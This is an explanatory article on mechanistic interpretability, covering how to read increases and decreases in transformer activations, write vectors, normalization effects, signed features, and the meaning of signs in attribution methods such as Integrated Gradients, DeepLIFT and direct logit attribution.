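# Interpreting the direction of activation changes in trained neural networks

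## What is measured when an activation goes up or down?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Each of these numbers is an activation, the value that some part of the network takes for that input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation, often study how these values change. They run a language model on two slightly different prompts, or run it before and after further training, and find that an activation has risen or fallen.

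The effect of an activation depends on how the rest of the network uses it, so a higher value can raise or lower the score of an answer. A rise sometimes means that the network is doing more of something, and a fall that it is doing less, but not always. Most of the evidence on this question comes from transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### The parts of a transformer

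A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and the later parts of the network communicate only by computing from its current contents and adding vectors to it.

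The model is a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The first block contains the attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives every position up to the current one a weight, with the weights summing to one. It then takes the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions, multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the stream receives the sum of their outputs.

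The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of neurons and works on each position separately. A neuron multiplies each entry of the stream by a fixed weight, sums the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then scales its write vector, a fixed direction, by that activation and adds it to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) gives the example of a model with ten layers of 3,000 neurons each, which makes 30,000 of these small updates for every token, only a few of them with a high weight. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each of its features also has an activation and a fixed direction, so we use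 "unit" to mean either a neuron or a feature.

Because every block only adds, the final state of the stream is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out by unrolling the layers:

final stream = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Normalization complicates this picture. The model normalizes the stream before each block and again before the output. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and bias. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that one can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division can't be folded in because the divisor depends on the whole stream, and therefore on every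 component that has added to it.

### Logits and the logit difference

At the end, the model compares the normalized stream with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A single logit is a poor measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so a rise in one logit may mean nothing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) address this in *The Hydra Effect* by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. Researchers more often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus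 the logit of "John".

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) bases its analysis on the fact that the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so that term cancels in the subtraction.

The logit difference also suits a network whose components add their outputs together. Apart from the effects of normalization, a component that adds 1 to the difference does so whatever the other components have done. Its effect on a probability, however, depends on where the probability started. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. They caution that the logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or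 because the wrong answer's fell, so they advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

### Up or down from what

An activation of 0.8 is high or low only relative to a reference value. Zero is the simplest reference, and it has a clear meaning for a unit because a unit at zero adds nothing to the stream. But zero may not be a typical value, or one the rest of the network ever receives. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled, though that average depends on which texts are in the dataset.

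A third choice is the value on another input. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" removes whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the mention of a landmark. The fourth is the value in the same network before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task or style of behaviour. This comparison is the hardest to interpret because fine-tuning may have changed the write vector and the answer directions as well as the activation.

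Suppose a unit's activation is 0.8. That is up from a baseline of zero, down from the unit's average of 1.1 over a large dataset, up from 0.5 on the Louvre prompt, and unchanged from 0.8 before fine-tuning. A report that an activation "increased" is therefore incomplete without the reference value.

### Activation, contribution and effect

Even with the reference value fixed, there are three different changes to measure. One is the change in the activation. Another is the change in its contribution, meaning what the unit itself adds to the score of the answer:

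contribution = a × (w · u)

Here a is the activation, w is the write vector and u is the answer direction. For a logit difference, u is the direction of the correct token minus the direction of the wrong one. The dot product w · u is positive if the write vector points towards the correct answer, negative if it points towards the wrong one, and zero if it favours neither. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses a version of this formula for a single logit and writes out the gain and divisor of the final normalization, which are part of u in the formula above.

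A neuron with a very high activation contributes nothing to the chosen comparison if its write vector is at right angles to u, and a neuron with a negative activation still adds to the stream, in the direction opposite to its write vector. Introductory accounts often leave out the second factor. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, equates a high activation with a higher impact on later layers and the output, and a low or zero activation with a disabled neuron. By the formula, only the claim about zero activation is correct.

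In a gated MLP like the ones in Llama 3, activations can go well below zero. A unit in such an MLP with w · u = −3 might have an activation of −0.1 on one prompt and −0.2 on another.

- At −0.1 the contribution is −0.1 × −3 = 0.3.
- At −0.2 the contribution is −0.2 × −3 = 0.6.

The activation fell and the unit's support for the answer doubled. If w · u had been +3, the same fall would have taken the contribution from −0.3 to −0.6. As long as w and u stay fixed, the change in contribution equals the change in activation times w · u, so we need the sign of w · u to tell whether a fall in activation raises or lowers the contribution.

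The remaining quantity is the change in the output when a researcher sets the activation by hand and lets the rest of the network run. In an invented example, a researcher moves this unit from −0.1 to −0.2 on a fixed prompt, which raises its own contribution to the logit difference by 0.3. The move also slightly changes the stream that later layers receive. If a later head then contributes 0.4 less to the logit difference, the logit difference ends up 0.1 lower. The activation and the output can therefore both go down while the unit's own contribution goes up.

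Causal inference calls the last two quantities the direct effect and the total effect. The direct effect passes straight from the component to the output, while the total effect also includes the changes the component causes along the way. McGrath and colleagues measured both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that call for a fact. They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since later layers might depend on it too. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures correlated poorly. They attribute this to later layers changing their outputs in a way that offsets the removal.

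Normalization also makes a component's contribution differ from the effect of removing it, even when no later layer is involved. The contribution formula treats the final divisor as a constant, but removing a head's output changes the divisor, which rescales what every other component contributes. Baroni and colleagues measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Over 1,000 text sequences, the contributions of attention heads to the correct token's logit differed from their true direct effects by 49% of the average effect. The discrepancy was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to divide by a constant. The formula therefore gives the exact breakdown of the sum in a given run, but only approximates what would happen if a term were missing.

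*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) contains a more extreme case. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has an unusually large write vector that points almost entirely away from the token directions, so by the formula it contributes next to nothing to any answer. Yet when the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the divisor grew sharply. All the logits moved closer together, their order stayed mostly the same, and the model's prediction became less certain. (In some cases a higher activation made it more certain, which the paper leaves unexplained.)

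### Attribution, ablation and activation patching

The methods for studying these quantities fall into two groups, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls observational and interventional. Observational methods read the internal state without changing it, while interventional methods change an activation and measure what happens to the output.

**Attribution** divides an output among the inputs or components that produced it. For components, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) frames the question as how much each head or MLP contributed to a single prediction. The simplest method, direct logit attribution, applies the contribution formula to each component in turn. It uses a single run, changes no activations, and keeps the final divisor at its value from that run.

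**Ablation** replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no information, usually zero or the dataset mean, and measures the change in the output. The input, the weights and everything computed before the replaced activation stay fixed, while everything that depends on it is recomputed. Papers differ on the order of subtraction. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) subtracts the answer's log-probability after ablation from its log-probability before, so a component that supported the answer gets a positive score. McGrath and colleagues write their formula as after minus before, so the same component gets a negative score.

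**Activation patching** replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. To find where a model represents which landmark a prompt names, a researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved value, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". As with ablation, the second run's input and all computation before the patch stay fixed. Patching also roughly preserves what the two prompts have in common, so it is more targeted than ablation, but the result can depend on which prompt supplies the value and which receives it.

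### Why a correlation leaves the direction open

Many findings about activations begin with a correlation rather than with attribution or intervention. For instance, a unit may be more active when the model refuses a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how little follows from such a correlation. If activations in a layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The activations may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may have encoded another concept that affects both. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the activations and measuring the refusal rate, but not by collecting more examples of the correlation.

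When a model generates text, a third possible explanation is that its earlier output affected the activation. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next run. For example, a unit may be active during refusals because the model has already written "I'm sorry". The output cannot affect activations within a single run, because the computation only moves forward.

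A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the influence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes suppression neurons, whose write vectors lower the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years. These neurons are active far more often when the next token is in that group, so the correlation alone would suggest that they promote it. The researchers suspect that such a neuron becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain. If so, the context both makes the year likely and activates the neuron, which then lowers the year's logit.

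This kind of reversal is not rare among units that respond to particular words. According to *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), more than 80% of the neurons that detect specific tokens have write vectors pointing away from the tokens that trigger them. That figure comes from comparing directions, without any intervention, so it describes the neurons' contributions but doesn't establish their total effect.

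Interventions on larger sets of units have also produced unexpected results. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activity statistically separates literary prose from AI-generated text, then found that removing them often improved the literary quality of the model's writing. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the most selective features are often not the ones with the largest causal effect. Similarly, *CRANE* (2026) reports that disabling neurons that are active mainly for one language does not necessarily impair the model's performance in that language.

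Some correlational scores have no direction. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* computes an information gain for the same neurons it scores by ablation. It sorts each neuron's activation into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt belongs to the "network" category or is an ordinary one. A neuron with high activation on network prompts can therefore get the same score as one with low activation on them. The score also doesn't indicate whether setting the neuron to zero would make the right answer more or less likely.

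## Does a higher activation mean more of what a unit stands for?

A higher activation means more of what a unit stands for if the activation can't go below zero. Such a unit adds nothing at zero and adds more of its write vector as its activation rises. But many units in current language models can have negative activations, and for them a higher activation may mean a weaker effect. Whether a unit's activation can be negative depends mostly on the activation function, the nonlinear function that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

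### Activation functions that dip below zero

The ReLU activation function returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron can add its write vector but never subtract it.

GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies the input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For large positive inputs, that probability is close to one, so the output is almost equal to z. For negative inputs, the output is always negative. It reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at an input near −0.75, and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that it approaches zero again as the input becomes more negative. SiLU, also called Swish, has a similar shape, with a minimum of about −0.28 at an input near −1.28.

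Because of this dip, a neuron's input and its activation can move in opposite directions. When the input rises from −3 to −1, the GELU output falls from −0.004 to −0.16. In a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, Oskin found that about 60% of all neuron inputs were below −0.75, where GELU falls as its input rises. This affects which tokens rank highest for a neuron. Oskin ranked tokens by a neuron's average input and by its average activation, then compared the top eight in each list. After correction for chance, the lists agreed at 67% with GELU and at 96% or more with two activation functions that always rise.

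How to interpret a value also depends on whether it is read before or after the activation function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose average input is −2.0. Its input reaches 3.5 to 3.9 on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and its most negative inputs, between −7.2 and −6.4, come mainly from "is" and "are". GELU turns an input of −7 into practically zero, which is closer to zero than the −0.05 it returns for the average input. The word "is" therefore leaves the neuron inactive and doesn't produce a large negative output, although the inputs alone look like a scale with speech verbs at one end and "is" at the other.

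Small negative outputs can still matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that reversing the sign of the negative SiLU outputs in a selected group of neurons harmed the model more than setting those outputs to zero. The paper concludes that the negative sign itself carries essential information. Part of the extra harm could simply come from the size of the change, since moving an output from −0.2 to 0.2 changes it twice as much as moving it to zero.

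### Gated neurons

In gated layers, negative activations can be as large as positive ones. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use such layers. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the normalized stream, the gate g and a linear value v, and multiplies them after passing only the gate through the activation function:

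activation = SiLU(g) × v

v can be any positive or negative number. With g = 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.9, so the activation is 5.7 if v is 2 and −5.7 if v is −2. A strongly negative gate makes the activation almost zero whatever v is. A slightly negative gate gives the activation the opposite sign to v. With g = −1, the activation is −0.54 if v is 2 and 0.54 if v is −2.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out a symmetry in this design. If we flip the signs of both the weights that compute v and the write vector, the neuron adds the same thing to the stream on every input, but its activation has the opposite sign. We can therefore interpret the sign of a gated neuron's activation only together with its write vector.

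Oskin tested what happens when researchers ignore the sign of an activation. Oskin named each component by the tokens its write vector promotes, amplified the component, and checked whether those tokens' scores moved more than the scores of tokens named for other components. Of the components that carried a prediction, 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B had negative activations, compared with none in GPT-2, which has no gates. For these negative components, the named tokens responded as expected in only 4% of edits in Llama and 11% in Qwen, because amplifying a negative activation subtracts more of the write vector. When Oskin accounted for the sign in naming the components, the success rate over all components rose from 52% to 96% in Llama and from 57% to 97% in Qwen.

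Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the language model OLMo-7B whose support for the word "when" falls as its activation rises. The activation is negative, and the neuron promotes "when", if the residual stream contains time-related words but not yet "when" itself. If the stream contains neither, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when".

Another OLMo neuron has a write vector that points away from "again". After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate is slightly negative and the linear value is positive, so the activation is slightly negative. The neuron therefore subtracts a vector that points away from "again", which adds support for "again". The researchers based these interpretations on weights and example texts, without interventions, and chose neurons they expected to be interpretable.

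A negative activation also need not mean the opposite of what a positive one means. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) examines a gated neuron with activations of up to 2.76 on code with minus signs and on text about positive and negative numbers. Its most negative activation, −4.53, occurs on a sentence with "it wasn't until 1817". The gate opens both for words of negation and for "until", and the sign of the linear value separates the two. "Until" is not the opposite of "negative", so a fall in this neuron's activation could mean that the text contains less mathematics or that it contains more language about time.

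### Detecting a concept and writing it

"What a unit stands for" is ambiguous. Researchers name some neurons after the inputs that activate them and others after the tokens they promote, and the two methods can give the same neuron opposite meanings. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions that gated neurons read with the directions they write, across 12 models. They call a neuron that detects a direction and adds more of it an enrichment neuron, and one that detects a direction and removes it a depletion neuron. A high activation in a depletion neuron means that the concept it detects is strongly present in the residual stream and that the neuron is reducing it.

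Many neurons also have a separate condition on the gate. In the paper's running example, the gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb, while the linear value measures how strongly the stream points towards "review". An enrichment neuron of this type adds more of "review" if the stream already points towards it, and pushes the stream further away if it already points away. Large activations of either sign therefore amplify whatever was already there.

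In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they also read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were enrichment neurons with a separate condition. In the last few layers of all 12 models, the balance shifted towards depletion. These shares depend on counting two directions as similar at a cosine of 0.5, a cutoff the paper describes as relatively permissive. Even so, the layer matters when we interpret a rise in activation, because neurons in late layers are more likely to remove what they detect.

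### Four cases

The contribution formula, a × (w · u), combines the sign of the activation with the direction of the write vector. Here u is now the direction of the concept. In the table, w · u is 1 when the write vector points towards the concept and −1 when it points away. The activation rises by 1 in every row.

| Write vector | Activation | Signed value | Magnitude | Contribution to the concept |
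|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the concept | Positive, 1 → 2 | Rises | Rises | Rises, 1 → 2 |
| Towards the concept | Negative, −2 → −1 | Rises | Falls | Rises, −2 → −1 |
| Away from the concept | Positive, 1 → 2 | Rises | Rises | Falls, −1 → −2 |
| Away from the concept | Negative, −2 → −1 | Rises | Falls | Falls, 2 → 1 |

The direction of the write vector alone determines whether the contribution rises or falls. The magnitude of the activation can mislead. If a neuron's write vector points towards the concept and its activation moves from −2 to −1, the magnitude falls but the contribution rises, because the neuron now subtracts less of the concept. "The neuron became more active" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean a higher signed value or a larger magnitude. Studies of preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, sort neurons into the same four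 groups.

A change that crosses zero doesn't fit in a single row. If the activation rises from −1 to 2, its magnitude falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to 2, while the contribution moves in one direction throughout.

### Directions whose sign is a convention

Researchers also study directions that don't belong to any single neuron, and for many of these the method doesn't determine the sign. A principal component is the line along which a set of activations varies most. Two opposite vectors describe that line equally well, and the software returns one of them. Singular vectors have the same ambiguity. They split a weight matrix into terms, each of which projects the input onto one direction, scales the result and outputs it along another. Reversing both directions leaves the term unchanged but reverses the sign of its coefficient on every input.

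Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, deal with this by labelling each neuron or singular vector with both the tokens it promotes most and the tokens it suppresses most. Their study of true-or-false answers includes any unit with a word for truth or falsity in either group. They stress that such a label describes what a direction writes, not its causal role. Some clearly labelled directions had no effect on the model's verdict, and others worked against it.

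Sentiment may be the best-studied axis with two named ends. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for this axis using short film reviews that contained either positive or negative adjectives. In one method, they grouped the residual stream vectors at the adjectives into two clusters, without using the positive or negative labels, and subtracted one cluster's centre from the other's. Either centre can be subtracted, and the choice determines whether "incredible" or "horrible" gets the higher value.

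Another of their methods searches for the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative review most changes the model's answer. This doesn't fix the sign either, since the swap is identical for a direction and its reverse. A third method trains a classifier on labelled examples, and the labels set the orientation. All three methods gave nearly the same axis, and swapping values along it changed the model's predictions, so the axis itself is not arbitrary.

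Zero is not necessarily the neutral point on such an axis. In the researchers' plot for the model Pythia-2.8b, the marked values run from −0.5 to −0.2, with negative words on the left, positive words on the right and a wide band of neutral words between them. A positive word can therefore have a negative activation, so we have to judge each activation relative to those of other words. The researchers take the width of the neutral band as a sign that other features share the direction. If they are right, a small shift within the band may be unrelated to sentiment.

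A word's position also depends on context. In GPT-2 Small, "doubt" starts on the negative side in "Don't doubt it" and moves to the positive side after a few layers. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 negated phrases, and the value changed sign between the first and tenth layers in at least 96% of them with each of the three methods for finding the direction. The rise in activation reflects the reversed meaning of the phrase.

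Ahmad and colleagues measure a unit's activation from a midpoint instead of from zero. The midpoint is halfway between the unit's activations on a true statement and on a matching false one. If these activations are 5 and 3, the midpoint is 4, and an activation of 3.5 is on the false side even though it is positive.

### Sparse autoencoders with one sign or two

Most sparse autoencoders remove the sign problem by design. The encoder computes feature activations that are never negative, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct the model's activations. A higher feature activation therefore always means more of that feature's direction in the reconstruction.

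The drawback of non-negative activations is that a concept with two opposite ends needs two features. Suppose the gender axis in a model's activations has the value −2 for "woman" and 2 for "man". One feature must then point towards "woman" and another towards "man". When the text changes from "woman" to "man", the first falls from 2 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 2, so a single movement along the axis looks like two separate changes. A researcher who follows only the "man" feature also can't tell a neutral word from "woman", because the feature is zero for both.

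*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that this constraint splits concepts that belong together. A common design, TopK, keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The paper's alternative keeps the k activations with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. When sentences differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman", one of the resulting features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The paper reports that its autoencoders, trained on four language models, reconstructed activations more accurately than the older designs at most sparsity levels and did better on seven tests of detecting and controlling concepts.

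Later evidence is mixed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signed version reconstructed activations worse than TopK in both the language model Pythia-160M and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. It also notes that allowing both signs effectively doubles an autoencoder's capacity without adding parameters. Better reconstruction could therefore come from the extra capacity, and wouldn't by itself prove that the model represents concepts as two-ended axes.

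Signed features also bring back the ambiguity that non-negative ones avoid. Flipping the signs of a feature's encoder weights, bias and decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because features are selected only by magnitude. The training objective also doesn't require the two ends of a feature to be opposites. They could be as unrelated as negation and "until" in the gated neuron above, so a researcher has to inspect examples from both ends before calling a fall in the feature "less" of anything.

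### Averages that hide changes in both directions

Studies usually average activation changes over prompts or units, and the average can hide the direction of the changes. Suppose a unit's activation shifts by 2, 2, −2 and −2 on four prompts. The mean shift is 0, even though the activation changed on every prompt. The mean absolute shift is 2, but it would also be 2 if all four shifts had been increases.

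It is clearer to total the increases and decreases separately, which here gives 4 up and 4 down. A reader can also recover the totals if a study reports both averages:

- increases per prompt = (mean size + mean shift) / 2
- decreases per prompt = (mean size − mean shift) / 2

In the example, both are equal to 1.

Averaging over different units adds another complication, because their write vectors may point in different directions. Suppose the four shifts belong to four units, and the two units that rose have write vectors pointing towards the answer, while the two that fell have write vectors pointing away from it. If w · u is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, each unit's contribution rises by 2, for a total of 8, although the mean change in activation is still zero. Researchers who want to measure the effect on the answer should therefore convert the shifts to contributions before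 adding them. They should still total the positive and negative contributions separately, because contributions also cancel heavily at the output.

An average also mixes how often a unit is active with how strongly. For a unit that is never negative:

mean activation = share of inputs on which it is active × mean activation on those inputs

A unit that is active on 10% of inputs, with a mean activation of 2 on those inputs, has an overall mean of 0.2. The overall mean doubles to 0.4 if the unit starts responding to more inputs, becoming active on 20% of them at the same strength, or if it stays active on 10% but responds more strongly, with a mean of 4.

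Oskin notes that for units with activations between 0 and 1, the mean can serve as the share of contexts in which the unit is active. This works if the values are close to 0 or 1. A unit whose activation is always 0.5 has the same mean as one that is fully active in half of the contexts and inactive in the rest.

Counting active units can also miss changes in what they contribute. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) compares two ways of generating answers by how often neurons in a LLaMA model are active, and counts a gated neuron as active whenever the gate's output is above zero. This count ignores the strength of the activation and the sign of the linear value. If a neuron's activation moves from −5 to 5 because its linear value changed sign, the count stays the same, even though the neuron has gone from subtracting its write vector to adding it.

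### A rise relative to the rest of the stream

Even a consistent rise in the value along a concept's direction may not increase what later layers receive, because normalization divides that value by a number that depends on the whole residual stream. Suppose the value rises from 4 to 5, while other components add so much that the divisor grows from 10 to 20. Later neurons then receive 0.25 instead of 0.4, so the concept makes up a smaller part of their input.

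The reverse can happen when the stream shrinks. Oskin notes that removing components makes the final divisor smaller, which inflates all the logits together. Researchers therefore need both the raw and normalized values to compare activations between prompts, layers or versions of a model. If the raw value rises and the normalized value falls, the unit is adding more of its write vector while later layers receive less of that direction.

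## What does the sign of an attribution score mean?

A negative attribution score means that an input or component lowers the output compared with some alternative, and the alternative depends on the method. It may be a slightly different value of the input, a baseline the researcher chose, or the absence of the component's write. The same input can therefore get a positive score from one method and a negative score from another, even when both calculations are correct.

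Most of these methods began as ways to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The formulas also apply to an activation inside the network, since the output is a function of that activation too.

### The gradient and gradient × input

The gradient is the rate at which the output f changes as an input x increases:

gradient = ∂f/∂x

A negative gradient means that a small increase in x would lower the output. It doesn't tell us whether the current value of x has lowered it. For f = −2x at x = −3, the gradient is −2, yet the input has raised the output from 0 to 6. Multiplying by the input takes its current value into account:

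gradient × input = x × ∂f/∂x

Here the score is −3 × −2 = 6, which is exactly how much larger f is than it would be with an input of zero. The score always equals this difference if f is proportional to x.

The slope of a nonlinear function can vary from point to point. For example, f(x) = 4x − x² is 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3, so an input of 3 has raised the output. The function peaks at x = 2 and is falling at x = 3, where its gradient is −2, so gradient × input is −6. The minus sign means only that moving the input slightly further from zero would lower the output.

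An input with a large effect can also get a score of zero. If f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that, both scores are zero at x = 2, although setting x to zero would lower the output by 1. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, has the same weakness.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Integrated Gradients uses more than one slope. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a reference value, called the baseline in work on attribution, to their actual values, and averages the gradient along the way:

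score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from b to x

For f = 4x − x² with a baseline of 0, the gradient falls from 4 at the baseline to −2 at x = 3. Its average is 1, so the score is 3 × 1 = 3. Gradient × input gave −6 for the same input, and both results are correct. The positive score means that raising x from 0 to 3 increased the output overall, and the negative score means that a further increase would lower it.

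The Integrated Gradients scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b), the output minus the baseline output. Gradient × input scores don't always add up this way. If f multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, gradient × input gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12, although the output is 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input a score of 3, for a total of 6.

A minus sign in this method means that moving the input from its baseline to its actual value lowered the output, so the choice of baseline can reverse the sign. For f = 2x at x = 1, the gradient is 2 everywhere:

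- With a baseline of 0, the score is (1 − 0) × 2 = 2.
- With a baseline of 3, the score is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4.

Now suppose x is the activation of a unit whose write vector points towards the answer, and 3 is its average over a dataset. The unit gets a positive score relative to zero because it supports the answer, but a negative score relative to the average because it supports the answer less than usual.

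The sum of the scores doesn't determine the individual ones. For example, if f = x(y − 1), moving x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Raising x first lowers the output by 1, because y is still 0. Raising x after y has reached 2 increases the output by 1. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs together, so these effects cancel and x gets a score of zero. A small negative score can likewise be what remains after two large, opposing effects mostly cancel.

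### Positive and negative parts in DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also needs a reference input, but it compares activations instead of averaging gradients. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input, and records the difference in each neuron's activation. In *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the method, the contributions to a neuron must add up to that neuron's difference. The method works backwards from the output in a single pass. An earlier neuron receives credit through every neuron it feeds, in proportion to its share of that neuron's difference.

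*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes that its method, DeepLIFT, can propagate importance scores even where the gradient is zero. A negative score means that the input's difference from the reference pushed the output down, so changing the reference can change the sign. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls the reference value the method's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear functions.

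That rule determines whether opposing contributions show up. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from one input and −3 from another, and both inputs are 0 in the reference. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs 0, just as it does in the reference.

The Rescale rule divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its total input, which gives 0 / −1 = 0, so both inputs get a score of zero. The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative parts separately and averages each part's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. The positive part raises the output by 2 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its score is 1. The negative part changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the output by 2 if it is added second, so its score is −1. The scores sum to zero under both rules, but only RevealCancel shows that one input was suppressing the neuron's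 output.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and passes it back through the layers while keeping the total constant. In the simplest version, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Another version sets separate weights, α and β, for the two signs:

- An input with a positive contribution gets α × its share of all positive contributions × the neuron's relevance.
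- An input with a negative contribution gets −β × its share of all negative contributions × the neuron's relevance.

Setting α − β = 1 keeps the total constant. For a neuron with a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contribute 3 and −2, the scores are:

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | −2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |

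With β = 0, no input can get a negative score if the starting relevance is positive, so the absence of negative scores is not evidence about the network. *Every Component Is a Lookup* criticizes these methods because different rules give different scores, which leaves it unclear what a score means or which rule is better.

Signs also multiply as scores propagate backward through the network. If a neuron lowers the output, an input that inhibits this neuron gets a positive score under the proportional rule. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the input or its weight is negative.

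### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores each component by projecting the vector it adds to the residual stream onto the answer direction u. This score equals gradient × input if we count only the direct path from the component to the output and treat the divisor in the final normalization as a constant. The implied baseline is a component that adds nothing.

A negative score means that the component's write points away from the answer, relative to whatever u compares the answer with. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", 3 to the logit of "John" and 0 on average across the vocabulary. Its score for "Mary" is −1 if "John" is the wrong answer, because the head raises the logit of "John" more. If we instead subtract the vocabulary average, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* does, the score is 2.

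Even with a fixed comparison, a negative score is ambiguous. The component may be responding to evidence in the prompt against the answer, or it may be erasing something that an earlier component wrote to the residual stream.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components clear space in the residual stream, since a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To measure how much of a component's output b remains in the stream a, they used a projection ratio:

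projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

A ratio of 1 means the full output remains, and a ratio of 0 means nothing remains along that direction.

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to nearly 0 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

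The researchers then subtracted the first head's output from the vectors that the six heads copy information from. The ratio after the third layer's attention stayed at 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. Most of the erasure therefore depended on these heads reading the earlier output and writing its negative.

Direct logit attribution gives the first head and the erasing heads opposite scores. Over 30 text samples, their scores for the model's top two predictions were correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. Someone who saw only the negative scores in the third layer might conclude that these heads had found evidence against the prediction.

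The first head's positive scores can also be misleading. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method gives this head a positive score for favouring "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score stayed about the same. The scores of four other heads, which the method had ranked highest on the test prompts, changed sharply.

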